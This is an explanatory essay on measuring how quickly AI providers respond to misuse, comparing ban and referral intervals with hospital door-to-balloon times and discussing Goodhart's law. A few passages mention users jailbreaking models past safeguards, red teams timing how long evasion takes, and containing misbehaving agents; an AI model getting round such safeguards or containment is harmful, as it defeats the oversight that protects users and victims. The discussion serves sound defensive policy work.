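# Response-time measures for AI incidents and whether they reflect less harm

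## What a response interval measures, in hospitals and at AI companies

The companies that run large AI models regularly catch people using them for fraud, hacking, child sexual abuse or planning violence. A company that catches someone can warn the user, close the account, tell the police, or do several of these. Almost all of this happens out of public view, so outsiders need a measure to judge it by, and one candidate is response time. Hospitals, ambulance services and fire brigades have published their response times for decades, and an AI provider could do the same. It is unclear whether a provider that acts faster on misuse also prevents more harm, or whether anyone outside the company could tell, since the company itself decides when the interval starts and ends.

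Response speed is a proxy measure, meaning that people track it because they think it changes with the outcome that matters. An outcome measure is a count or rate of the harm itself, such as deaths, successful attacks or money stolen. Proxies are popular because outcomes are slow to appear and hard to attribute. An AI company knows within the hour when it closed an account, but it may never learn what the user went on to do.

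### The five parts of a response interval

A response interval is the time between a defined start event and a defined stop event in handling an incident. A figure such as "two days" means very little until someone has decided when the clock starts and stops, which cases to count, which to exclude, and which statistic to use to summarize the rest.

The starting point is the easiest part of a response interval to underrate. If someone uses an account to write scam messages, the clock could start at the first scam message, at the first automated flag, or when an employee opened the file, and these can be weeks apart.

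The choice of when to stop the clock creates a different problem, because an organisation can stop it without fixing anything. According to INACH's *digiQ's 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report*, the monitoring group digiQ timed how long social media platforms took to assess illegal posts that ordinary users had flagged. The median was 41 days for Facebook and half an hour for TikTok, yet almost 80% of the content flagged on TikTok stayed up. The clock stopped when TikTok had assessed a post, whether or not it removed the post.

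Then there are the cases counted. In September 2025 researchers for a campaign group reported 20 harmful ChatGPT answers through OpenAI's own form, using the account of a 13-year-old in Ireland, and watched the inbox for two weeks. One reply came, after seven days, as the group recounts in Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. Count only the answered reports and OpenAI's response time is seven days. Count all 20 and the median is "more than two weeks", because most of the clocks were still running when the test ended. (The researchers timed replies. OpenAI may have acted on some of the reports without writing back.)

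Exclusions are often reasonable. A provider might leave out accounts that the police asked it to keep open during an investigation, since the police caused the delay. But a provider could also use any exclusion to keep other slow cases out of the measure by classifying them as excluded.

The choice of summary statistic causes the largest differences between honestly reported figures. In an invented example, a provider restricts ten accounts in a month, and the hours from first signal to restriction are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 6, 30 and 148. The mean is 20 hours, the median (the midpoint when the cases are in order) is 3 hours, and the 90th percentile (the time within which nine in ten cases were over) is 30 hours. The provider restricted 80% of the accounts within 24 hours. All four figures are correct, but the provider will look almost seven times as fast if it quotes its median instead of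 its mean.

If an exclusion rule removes the 148-hour case, the mean drops below 6 hours and the median doesn't change. Suppose instead that the case stays in and the provider buys software that halves the eight shortest times. The median falls by half, to 1.5 hours, but the total time the ten accounts stayed open falls only from 200 hours to 189.

If harm builds up steadily for as long as an account is open, that improvement reduced it by about 5%. If most of the harm happens in the first hour, the quick cases are the ones to speed up, and the median is a better guide than it looks. The right statistic therefore depends on how harm accumulates over time. Nobody knows in general how harm from AI misuse accumulates, though doctors have a fairly good idea of how it does in one human organ.

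### Heart attacks and door-to-balloon time

Cardiologists have the longest record of holding institutions to a response interval and then counting the deaths.

The heart muscle gets its blood through the coronary arteries on its surface. In most heart attacks, a clot forms on a ruptured fatty deposit and partly or completely blocks one of these arteries. A STEMI (ST-elevation myocardial infarction) is a heart attack in which the blockage is usually complete. Doctors recognise it by a characteristic pattern on the electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity.

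Heart muscle beyond the blockage gets almost no oxygen. Its cells can survive for perhaps 20 minutes before they begin to die and are replaced by scar tissue, which cannot contract. The loss is fastest at the start. In experiments on dogs that Keith Reimer, Robert Jennings and colleagues published in 1977, a little under 40% of the threatened heart wall had died after 40 minutes of blockage, and about 70% after six hours. The pace varies widely in people, because some patients have side vessels that supply a little blood and some clots open and close by themselves. Still, saving half an hour early rescues more muscle than saving half an hour late.

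Primary PCI (percutaneous coronary intervention) is an emergency procedure to reopen a blocked heart artery. A cardiologist threads a thin tube called a catheter from the wrist or groin to the heart, passes a wire through the clot, usually inflates a small balloon to restore blood flow, and leaves a metal mesh tube called a stent in place. "Primary" means that the procedure is the first treatment, used instead of clot-dissolving drugs. Door-to-balloon time is the time from the patient's arrival at the hospital to the reopening of the artery. In that time, staff must record an electrocardiogram, a doctor must read it correctly, the hospital must call in the catheter team (from home, if it is night), porters must move the patient, and the cardiologist must pass the wire through the clot.

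The 90-minute standard came from comparing PCI with clot-dissolving drugs. A nurse can start a drug infusion within about half an hour of arrival, while a catheter team needs longer. Randomised trials had found that PCI gave better results, but its advantage shrinks as the extra wait grows. The American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association therefore recommended in 1999 that hospitals inflate the balloon within 90 minutes, give or take 30, and they made 90 minutes the goal in their 2004 guideline. A national campaign later pressed hospitals to meet it. The standard was a judgement about how long PCI could be delayed and still give better results than the drugs, and it doesn't mark a sudden change in the heart muscle.

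Door-to-balloon time has all five parts of a response interval. The clock starts at arrival and stops when the artery opens. The measure covers STEMI patients who receive primary PCI, with exclusions such as patients whose treatment had to wait for resuscitation. Hospitals summarise the result as a median or as the share treated within 90 minutes. The interval leaves out everything before arrival. A patient who stayed at home with chest pain for three hours can have far more dead heart muscle than one who called an ambulance at once, yet the same door-to-balloon time.

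### From first misuse to public disclosure at an AI provider

An AI provider's response has more stages than a hospital's, and it has no door.

OpenAI described most of the stages of a response in its European transparency filing for 2024. Classifiers, which are models that sort content into categories of possible harm, scan what users upload or share. Human moderators check what the classifiers flag. The company then acts on the content or the account, and a user who loses an account can generally appeal to a human. In serious cases, the provider also tells the police or the victims and, as a separate stage, the public.

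AI incident response has little shared vocabulary. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists harmonised terminology among the field's needs, and the industry, government and civil society leaders consulted for it ranked common incident-response playbooks third for cost-effectiveness. Descriptive names are enough here for the interval between each pair of stages.

| From | To | Interval |
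|---|---|---|
| Harmful activity begins | Automated signal | Detection time |
| Automated signal | Human review begins | Queue time |
| Human review begins | Decision | Review time |
| Decision | Account action | Enforcement time |
| Account action | Referral to police or notice to victims | Referral time |
| Referral or notice | Public disclosure | Disclosure time |

Queue, review and enforcement time add up to the signal-to-action time, which runs from the first recorded sign of misuse to a restriction on the account or system. Adding detection time, the period before anyone noticed the misuse, gives the onset-to-action time. Notification time can overlap the other intervals in the table. It runs from when the provider learns of an incident to when it tells the police, a regulator, those affected or the public. A company can argue that it "learned" at the signal, at the review or only at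 the decision, so laws that set reporting deadlines have to settle which of these counts.

Signal-to-action time corresponds to door-to-balloon time, and onset-to-action time corresponds to the whole period from first chest pain to open artery. The analogy is weak in one respect. The ambulance crew, the clerk and the patient all know roughly when the patient came through the hospital door, but a signal exists only if the provider built a detector sensitive enough to fire and kept the record.

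Measuring response time from the first signal can make better monitoring look like slower response. Suppose a provider's detector fires 10 hours after a fraud begins, and staff close the account 4 hours later. The provider then installs a more sensitive detector, which fires 2 hours into a similar fraud but on weaker evidence, so staff take 10 hours to confirm the fraud and close the account. Signal-to-action time has risen from 4 hours to 10, even though onset-to-action time has fallen from 14 hours to 12 and the fraudster has had 2 hours less access.

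The stages also don't always come in the table's order. When OpenAI's classifiers identify possible child sexual abuse material, OpenAI temporarily removes the content before a human moderator reviews it. The response time could be seconds if the clock stops at the removal, and much longer if it stops when OpenAI closes the account. For lesser violations, OpenAI keeps a tally for each user, sends automatic warnings, and may disable the service or terminate the account if the misuse continues. If OpenAI warns a user three times over a month and then bans them, the signal-to-action time could reasonably mean the month since the first violation or the time since the last, which may be only minutes.

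"Account action" also means different things at different companies. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, compelled four AI companion apps to explain how they dealt with users between July and September 2025. In *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, eSafety records that Chub AI said it deleted the accounts of users who submitted child abuse images, while Nomi suspended users for seven days if they repeatedly asked for such material (eSafety did not consider that appropriate). Character.AI reported banning or suspending users when it detected new abuse material in the model's output, but not when it detected requests for it in their prompts. A response interval that ends at suspension would never have ended for those prompts. OpenAI has since added milder steps that could also mark the end of the interval. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat in which someone fixates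 on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account after several such endings, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*.

A referral to the police may come well before anyone is protected. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, describes the case of a Brazilian farmer whom police accused of discussing with ChatGPT, over two months, plans to kill his eight-year-old son. OpenAI reportedly told the FBI, the FBI told Brazil's Ministry of Justice, and the arrest followed. The man denies guilt through his lawyer. OpenAI's notification time in such a case ends when it tells the FBI, but any protection the boy got began with the later arrest.

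### What providers publish now

AI companies mostly publish counts. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) covers January to June 2026, when the company banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. The figures for the two halves of 2025 come from the 2025 and January 2026 editions of the same page.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned per 100 appeals |
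|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 1,450,000 | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11,400,000 | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6 |

Bans rose almost eightfold in half a year. That could reflect more misuse, more users, better detectors, a lower threshold for banning, or waves of automated sign-ups, and Anthropic gives no explanation alongside the number. In August 2025, Anthropic listed only breaches of its usage policy as grounds for a ban. By January 2026, it had added breaches of its consumer and commercial terms and of its rules on which countries it serves, so the total may include people who only logged in from an unsupported country as well as hackers. The wider wording was in place before the jump, so it can't explain the jump by itself.

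The appeals column comes closest to a balancing measure, a figure that an organisation publishes beside a target to show what gets worse as it pursues that target. If a provider bans people faster by checking less, wrongful bans should rise. The share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled between the last two periods. Careless banning could explain that increase, but so could more lenient reviewers or a change in who appeals. There were only about 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans, so the overturned cases are weak evidence about the bans that nobody contested.

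Counts also change when a company changes its detection tools or its unit of counting. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic sent 5,005 pieces of content to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for child sexual abuse material. For the first half of 2026, it counted reports instead of pieces of content and listed 15,079. Of those, 2,018 came from a classifier for images that were not yet in any database, so some of the rise reflects better detection. None of Anthropic's figures includes timing, so readers cannot work out whether a typical banned account had been active for a minute or a month.

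OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the same American centre for January to June 2026. It also lists 620 government requests for user data other than the content of chats, 146 that included chat content, and 28 emergency requests. The figures for the previous half-year were 224, 75 and 10. The authorities initiated the government requests, so those counts don't measure how quickly OpenAI contacts the authorities. The page doesn't give a count of banned accounts.

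The only figure for referrals from AI companies to law enforcement comes from OpenAI, which announced on 30 October 2026 that it had made over 200 in the third quarter. Rijo points out that OpenAI did not give the countries or agencies involved, any arrests or charges, a figure for an earlier quarter, or the number of users or conversations. OpenAI wrote that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news stories, one about the Brazilian farmer. He was released on 13 August after 54 days in custody, so he was arrested around 20 June, before the third quarter began. His case therefore seems to predate the period the total covers.

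OpenAI also promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026. OpenAI says it will explain how it trains its systems to detect, investigate and respond to violence and similar problems, and will include anonymised examples and "relevant data". Rijo notes that OpenAI has not named the metrics, so it is unclear whether they will include a response interval.

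OpenAI already publishes one response interval because European law requires it. Under Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, hosting services must report how many notices of illegal content they received and the median time they took to act. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains how to read its medians, which the company gives in hours in separate spreadsheets. They cover notices that users and officially recognised "trusted flaggers" in the EU submitted during 2025. A median of "0 hours" means between 1 and 30 minutes, and a category with a single notice has no median.

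For a broad category such as the protection of minors, OpenAI's summary figure is the median of the subcategories' medians, without weighting by the number of notices. If three subcategories had medians of 1, 2 and 200 hours, and the first two received five notices each while the third received 5,000, the published figure would be 2 hours, even though the typical person who complained would have waited more than a week. OpenAI also closes some notices without action when it finds no violation, and it does not explain in the cover letter whether the median includes them.

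The larger limitation is that the response interval starts with a complaint from outside the company. Nobody outside sees a private chat in which a user builds malware or plans an attack, so nobody sends a notice. For content it finds on its own initiative, OpenAI reports the type of content, the detection method and the restriction it applied, but not the response time.

Anthropic files on the same European template. Its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), an overview of the filing for May to December 2025, describes classifiers that monitor conversations in real time and mentions action against accounts, but gives no response interval. Any median for notices would be in the accompanying spreadsheet. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives a signal-to-action, onset-to-action or notification time on their main transparency pages.

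Outsiders will soon have somewhat more access to OpenAI's records. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with stricter rules. According to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*, these include a yearly independent audit and a duty to give regulators data on request. But the auditors will check compliance with the Digital Services Act, and the interval in Article 15 still starts when someone complains.

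## The case for holding AI companies to response times

People who want AI companies to publish response times argue that a company can fairly be held responsible for what it controls. An AI provider decides how many reviewers to employ, how to sort the flags waiting for them, and whether staff can close an account overnight without a manager's approval. It is therefore responsible if a flag sits unread for nine days, even though it can't choose who signs up or control what a fraudster does with a finished scam email.

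Researchers who study heart attack care chose their measure on similar grounds. Bradley, Curry and colleagues (2009), in *Research in action*, note that hospitals directly control the time from arrival to treatment but have less control over how long patients take to arrive. Both periods affect a hospital's death rate.

Response times are also easy to collect. Software records when an account is flagged, when a case is opened and when the account is closed, so the provider can calculate the intervals without estimating. Engineers already do this for outages. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) used the incident records of a service that runs AI models to measure how long staff took to detect, diagnose and mitigate each failure. In April 2025, a quarter of the incidents took more than about 32 hours to mitigate. In May, a quarter took more than about 49 hours, an increase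 the paper attributes to the time taken by manual fixes. These incidents were reliability failures rather than misuse, but providers can time account bans in the same way.

Providers also accumulate data on response times quickly, while serious harm is rare. Anthropic's bans averaged about 63,000 a day in the first half of 2026. A provider on that scale could detect a slowdown in its reviews within a week. But it might find only one or two violent attacks planned with its chatbot each year, and it would learn almost nothing from a change of one case.

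The argument advocates care about most is that response times can reveal a slow organisation before a disaster does. A company that takes nine days to read a flag about credit card scams may well take nine days to read one about a planned shooting. It might not if it reads the most serious flags first, so response times work better as an early warning when the company reports them by severity.

### How American hospitals got faster

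In 2004 and 2005, fewer than half of American STEMI patients had their artery reopened within the recommended 90 minutes. That share had barely changed for several years, although hospitals had improved on many other measures of heart care. A few hospitals met the standard, and Elizabeth Bradley, Harlan Krumholz and colleagues at Yale set out to learn what those hospitals did differently.

The Yale group used a national registry to find about 35 hospitals whose median over their last 50 cases was 90 minutes or less. They visited 11 of those that had improved most, and interviewed 122 staff, including cardiologists, nurses, ambulance crews and administrators. The interviews gave them a list of practices that might explain the speed. To test the list, they surveyed a random sample of 365 hospitals and compared the answers with the hospitals' door-to-balloon times. They published the results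 in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2006. Bradley and colleagues give these figures for the time that went with each practice:

| Hospital practice | Minutes faster |
|---|---|
| Expecting the catheter team within 20–30 minutes of the page, instead of later | 16 |
| Calling the team on the strength of an electrocardiogram from the ambulance, while the patient is still on the way | 15 |
| Summoning the whole team with a single call | 14 |
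| Giving staff prompt feedback on their times | 9 |
| Letting an emergency doctor call in the team, instead of a cardiologist | 8 |

Each figure holds the other practices at their average. Hospitals that kept a cardiologist in the building at all times were also faster. The survey can't prove that the practices made hospitals faster, since a hospital that trusts its emergency doctors to call in the team may have better emergency doctors. But most of the practices remove an obvious wait, so they plausibly saved at least some of those minutes.

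The American College of Cardiology based a campaign on the findings, the Door-to-Balloon Alliance, which it launched in November 2006 with the American Heart Association and 37 other organisations. The goal was for member hospitals to treat 75% of their patients within 90 minutes, excluding those transferred from another hospital. To join, a hospital's management had to commit to that goal. In return, the hospital got a toolkit, workshops and a plan based on the practices it lacked. About 1,000 of the 1,400 American hospitals that perform primary PCI joined.

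*A Campaign to Improve the Timeliness of Primary Percutaneous Coronary Intervention* (Krumholz, Bradley and colleagues, 2008) explains that the organisers favoured practices that any hospital could adopt quickly and cheaply. They made the ambulance electrocardiogram optional, despite its strong link with speed, because a hospital doesn't fully control what ambulance crews do. They left out the round-the-clock cardiologist, the kind of practice they considered controversial or costly. They also asked for very little new data, and encouraged hospitals to use the timings most already sent to Medicare, the American government's health insurance programme for older people.

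The public pressure came from Medicare, whose agency has published the share of patients treated within the recommended time since 2005, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors. Heart care is profitable and hospitals compete for it, so a hospital with a poor published figure could lose patients as well as be embarrassed. The agency was also starting to attach modest payments to the target. Krumholz stressed that money had little to do with it. "Nobody said, 'Pay me more,'" he told O'Reilly (2010), in *Hospitals make big strides in delivering timely angioplasties*.

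A single figure for the whole interval could change so much because the interval spans several departments, and none of them had been responsible for the total. An emergency doctor and a cardiologist could both work quickly while the patient waited for one to reach the other by phone. In many hospitals the emergency doctor read the electrocardiogram and phoned a cardiologist, who decided whether to call in the catheter team. Letting the emergency doctor make that decision removes a step, but the team will sometimes come in for a patient who doesn't need it, and cardiologists give up a decision that used to be theirs.

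Other changes needed even more cooperation. A single call works only if there is a single list of who is on duty, and Bradley, Nallamothu and colleagues (2008), in *Contemporary evidence*, point out that rival groups of cardiologists may have to agree on that list. In their survey of 797 hospitals joining the Alliance, only 30% used at least four of the five practices in the table, and 9% used none.

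Baptist Memorial Hospital-DeSoto in Mississippi was missing the Alliance's goal in November 2007, and its average in the worst month was 147 minutes. By 2009 it was treating 96% of patients within 90 minutes and averaging less than an hour. Debbie Stubblefield, who directed its emergency services, told O'Reilly that no single fix was responsible. The staff had learned an acceptable time for each part of the process, starting with 10 minutes to have an electrocardiogram done and read by a doctor. An AI provider could similarly set a limit for each stage of its response (queue, review and enforcement) under one published total.

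The national figures improved substantially. *Improvements in Door-to-Balloon Time in the United States* (Krumholz, Herrin and colleagues, 2011) analysed the cases that hospitals had reported to Medicare, about 50,000 a year. The share of patients treated within 90 minutes rose from 44.2% in 2005 to 91.4% in the first nine months of 2010. A 2006 change in the exclusions may account for some of that rise, according to Cardiovascular Business' *Circ*, a trade report on the study. The median time fell from 96 minutes to 64.

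Waiting times fell most for the groups that had waited longest. The median for black patients fell from 111 minutes to 69, so their gap with the overall median shrank from 15 minutes to 5. Times also fell by more than the average for women and patients over 75. This matters to advocates because an organisation can lower its median by speeding up cases that were already quick. Hospitals might have done some of that, but they must also have sped up slower cases.

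By a rough calculation, the reorganisation was large enough to explain much of the improvement. O'Reilly gives the share of Alliance hospitals that used each practice when they joined and again in early 2008, about a year later. The share that let emergency doctors call in the team rose from 52.1% to 59.7%, the share with single-call systems from 30.6% to 37.3%, and the share with feedback within a week from 61.2% to 78.6%. Multiplying the change in each of the five practices by the minutes in the table and adding the results gives an average saving of 5 to 6 minutes. The national median was falling by about 6 minutes a year. The calculation treats the survey's associations as if they were effects.

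The reason the hospitals reorganised is less clear. Joining the Alliance doesn't seem to have mattered much. *National Efforts to Improve Door-to-Balloon Time* (2009) compared patients at 831 hospitals and found that the odds of treatment within 90 minutes were 1.16 times as high at hospitals that had been members for at least three months. If non-members treated 75% of their patients in time, members would have treated about 78% in time.

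One explanation is that non-members could use the Alliance's materials for free and faced the same published Medicare figures. Advocates of public reporting can therefore argue that publishing the figures influenced members and non-members alike. But there was no comparison group of American hospitals without published figures, so nobody can separate the effect of publication from the effects of the research, the campaign and the payments. Krumholz and colleagues declined to credit any single cause.

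### What faster treatment seemed to be worth

Doctors went to this trouble because they believed that faster treatment saved lives. The most detailed evidence came from Rathore, Curtis and colleagues, who published *Association of door-to-balloon time and mortality in patients admitted to hospital* in the *BMJ* in 2009.

In this cohort study, researchers tracked patients' outcomes without assigning their treatment. It covered 43,801 STEMI patients who had primary PCI in 2005 and 2006 at hospitals in a national registry. It excluded patients transferred from other hospitals and those who had first received clot-dissolving drugs. The median door-to-balloon time was 83 minutes, and 4.6% of the patients died in hospital.

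Earlier studies had usually sorted patients into broad bands of waiting time, or had assumed that every extra minute adds the same risk. Rathore and colleagues used a more flexible statistical model that let the data determine the shape of the curve. They adjusted for age, sex, race, medical history, the patient's condition on arrival, the location of the blockage and the type of hospital. Their estimates were:

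| Door-to-balloon time | Estimated deaths in hospital per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|
| Half an hour | 30 |
| 1 hour | 35 |
| 1½ hours | 43 |
| 2 hours | 56 |
| 2½ hours | 70 |
| 3 hours | 84 |
| 4 hours | 103 |

On this curve, cutting the time to treatment from 90 minutes to 60 would prevent 8 deaths per 1,000 patients, and cutting it from 60 to 30 would prevent another 5. Rathore and colleagues concluded that hospitals should treat patients as soon as possible and shouldn't stop improving once they met the guideline.

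The weakness of this evidence is that the patients who waited longest were also older and more likely to arrive with heart failure (12.1% of those who waited two hours or more, against 6.8% of those who waited less than an hour). More than half of the patients treated fastest arrived on a weekday between 8 am and 4 pm, compared with under a quarter of those treated slowest. The researchers adjusted for what the registry recorded, but acknowledged that unmeasured differences might explain some of the link. For example, a doctor may spend 20 minutes stabilising a sicker patient before treatment, and the data can then make it look as if the delay caused the harm.

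The benefit also varied widely between patients. About one in ten arrived in cardiogenic shock, meaning the heart was too weak to supply the body with blood. Among the rest, the raw death rate was nearly the same for those treated in under an hour (1.7%) as for those treated in 60 to 89 minutes (1.8%), and it reached 3.6% only for waits of two hours or more. For the patients in shock, the study's totals imply death rates of about 19% for treatment in under an hour, 24% for 60 to 89 minutes and 39% for two hours or more.

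Rathore and colleagues report that risk still rose in their adjusted model when they excluded the patients in shock. But most of the difference below 90 minutes came from a small group of very sick people. If AI misuse is similar, speeding up bans by hours will achieve little in the typical case but could achieve a lot in the few worst ones.

The same study helps explain why advocates don't just ask each hospital to count its deaths. Half the patients went to hospitals that did about 144 primary PCIs a year or fewer. At the estimated death rates, a hospital of that size would lose about six patients a year with a 90-minute wait and five with a 60-minute wait. Chance alone can change such a small number by two or three from one year to the next, so the hospital could save a life every year without being able to show it. But a half-hour improvement in the wait would be obvious from its 144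 timings.

Some advocates went further and treated the faster times as proof of saved lives. In the American College of Cardiology's *Study Reflects Achievements of ACC’s Door-to-Balloon Campaign* (2011), the college's president, David Holmes, credited the campaign with saving lives, and in the same statement said it was critical to see how the approach affected mortality. Two years later, the college's *NCDR Study Shows D2B Times for STEMI Have Improved* (2013) reported that in-hospital mortality had hardly changed as the times fell.

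### Proposals for AI companies

Simeon Campos, founder of the French non-profit SaferAI, has suggested that AI companies track the average time they take to close an account engaged in misuse. He was referring to models offered through an API, which lets customers' own software send requests to the model. His sense was that if the average is above one day, a provider has little chance of preventing state actors from using its models for a lot of misuse, except for operations that need major scale.

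A government hacking team might need a model for only an afternoon to adapt a piece of malware, so a ban on the third day would come after it had finished. A campaign that runs thousands of fake personas for months needs its accounts to last, so even a slow ban would hurt it.

This argument depends on onset-to-action time, because the hackers benefit from every hour of access, including the hours before anyone notices them. A provider that started the clock at its first automated flag could report an average of ten minutes even if a state actor had kept access for a month. The average is also a poor test because state hackers are presumably better at hiding than ordinary fraudsters. Their accounts would be among the slowest to close, and thousands of quick spam bans would hide those delays in the average. Ten accounts with an average of 20 hours would pass Campos's test even if one of them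 had stayed open for six days.

Campos based the one-day limit on judgement rather than data. He also wanted providers to release the logs of the five most severe cases and to estimate how many users each month have meaningful "jailbroken" interactions, in which they get a model to ignore its safeguards. The logs would show what the misuse consisted of, and the estimate would include users the provider never banned.

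He later co-wrote *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which asks developers to choose "key control indicators", measurable proxies for how well a safeguard works. Its example is a safeguard's success rate, but a response time would also fit the definition. The developer would then have to state how quickly it must respond to keep the risk acceptable, which is more demanding than publishing a median response time and leaving readers to judge it.

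*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) shows how a developer might set that level. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below some limit. In this one, the developer hires a red team, people who act as attackers, and records how many harmful requests each member gets the model to fulfil as they spend more time evading its safeguards. The developer then adjusts those counts to account for safeguards assessed separately, such as account bans.

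As a made-up example, suppose a skilled attacker needs ten hours of attempts to get a usable answer. If the provider usually bans such an account after three hours, the attacker has to keep opening new ones and may lose progress each time. A ban after three days would come too late to prevent that answer. A provider could use results like these to replace Campos's one day with a separate figure for each type of misuse. The results would be the closest AI equivalent of the mortality curve for heart attacks, although they would come from paid testers rather than actual victims.

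For AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, researchers have proposed measuring response times over much shorter periods. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, judges monitoring after release partly by "Time-to-Contain" and "Patch Half-Life". Judging by their names, these measure how long it takes to contain a misbehaving agent and how long the underlying weakness goes unfixed. The aim is to limit how far the damage spreads and how long an attacker stays inside the system.

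An operator can contain an agent without shutting it down. *SoK* recommends that, at a sign of trouble, the operator pause the agent's ability to act, make it simulate its next steps, require a human's approval, and revoke its credentials. It also recommends tamper-evident logs with synchronised clocks. Such logs would address one worry about self-reported response times, because an auditor could recalculate the times from the raw events.

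*AIR* (2026), which presents an incident response system for agents, splits the response into three intervals. Check time runs from when an event triggers one of the system's rules to when the system decides that an incident has occurred. Response time is how long the system takes to contain the problem and repair what the agent did. Eradication time is how long it then takes to write a new rule to prevent a repeat. This last interval is unusual and useful, since a provider that closes an account quickly but leaves the loophole open may soon have to close another account.

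*AIR* also reports check and response times relative to the time the agent spent on its task. An agent can delete a folder in two seconds, so a thirty-second response that would be excellent against a human fraudster could be useless against an agent. *AIR* states that its figures are not comparable with the usual measures for security breaches, which are often in days or months. Check time, like any measure that starts at a signal, misses harmful behaviour that triggers no rule.

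Regulators have mostly asked for narrower intervals, such as the European median for outside complaints and deadlines for notifying the authorities. None of these proposals yet gives AI companies what American hospitals had in 2005, a single definition that everyone accepted and a public agency that published the results. Bradley and colleagues also argue that learning from the best performers works only if they willingly share their methods, and is unlikely to work where organisations guard them as trade secrets. AI companies have a commercial reason for secrecy and a reasonable security one, since publishing how a detector works could help people evade it.

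Companies could still practise responding to incidents together. Gekker and colleagues argue that existing models of incident response don't suit the risks of frontier AI, and they call for exercises that simulate events such as the theft of a model or the corruption of its training process. The exercises would test how well providers and the businesses that use their models detect trouble and coordinate. Because observers would know exactly when the simulated attack began, an exercise could also measure onset-to-action time for emergencies too rare to have left any record.

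## The case against response times, and for counting harm instead

People who argue for publishing response times assume that a provider will prevent more harm if it responds faster. The best arguments against that assumption come from economists and from engineers who keep large websites running. Few of them were thinking about AI misuse, but most of their reasoning applies to it. People who accept that reasoning usually want companies to count harm instead, which is also difficult.

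### Effort follows the measure

By 1975, economists had found fairly stable relationships between the money supply and interest rates, and governments hoped to use them to steer the economy. That year Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, warned that a regularity of this kind "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*).

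The version of Goodhart's law that people now usually give, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, goes further than Goodhart did. Back of Mind's *goodhart as epistemologist* points out that someone in his job could hardly have opposed targets in general. He also didn't mean that the regularities were flukes. *What Is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that a regularity can be real and still depend on the institutions of the period the data come from.

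Even if the AI providers that close accounts fastest today also have the fewest victims, a large and experienced safety team might explain both. If a regulator starts ranking providers by speed, a company with a weak team can install software that immediately bans every flagged account. Its response time will match the leaders', but it will still miss what an experienced investigator would have found.

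In the same decade, the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the number, and the more it distorts the work it is meant to monitor. His claim is harsher than Goodhart's law because it predicts some dishonesty, which Goodhart's law does not require. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) mentions a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her geography classes the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

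The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom were more interested in honest workers. In one of their examples, a homeowner hires a builder who divides his attention between finishing on time, which she can measure, and working carefully, which she can't. He cares how many hours he works but not how he splits them between the two tasks, and for a flat fee he will willingly work a certain number, say 40 a week. If he takes no care at all, the job is worth nothing to her, however promptly he finishes.

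Under the flat fee, the builder has no reason to favour either task, so he will split his 40 hours however the homeowner asks. If she adds a bonus for finishing early, each hour he moves from careful work to speed earns him more money without making him work any longer, so he moves all of them. Even a small bonus has this effect, because it makes an hour of speed pay more than an hour of care. The homeowner therefore does best to offer no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home renovation contracts rarely reward punctuality, although delays are common and miserable. Commercial construction contracts often do reward it, and commercial buyers are better able to specify and check quality.

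The result is this stark because the two tasks compete for every hour and careless work is worthless. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a more general formula, in which the best reward for the measured task is

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

divided by a positive number that grows with the worker's dislike of risk and with the error in the measurement. B₁ is the value of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the value of a little more on the unmeasured one. C₁₂ is positive if effort on one task makes effort on the other more costly, and negative if it makes it easier. C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder as the worker does more of it.

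Suppose another hour of speed is worth 1 and another hour of care is worth 3. If C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5, the formula gives 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the employer should discourage speed. If the ratio is −0.5, the formula gives 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, and she should reward speed far more than she would for its own value alone.

So a lot depends on whether an AI company has to give up care to gain speed. The care that outsiders can't see includes searching for misuse that no detector flagged, checking whether a banned user has come back, and working out how they got past the safeguards. Early improvements in speed probably don't take time from this work. American hospitals saved minutes by cutting phone calls, and a provider could save hours by letting night staff close accounts without a manager. After the pointless waits are gone, the company can only get much faster by spending less time on each case or by moving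 people from other work.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one group of workers and the rest to another. A provider could time the staff who review flags but not the investigators. But it would still set both groups' budgets, and its published figures would cover only the reviewers' work.

### Averages that hide real improvements

Website engineers have for years had a response-time target called mean time to recovery (MTTR), which is the average length of an outage. In *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a report for Google on site reliability engineering, Štěpán Davidovič tested whether MTTR would show an improvement that had definitely happened.

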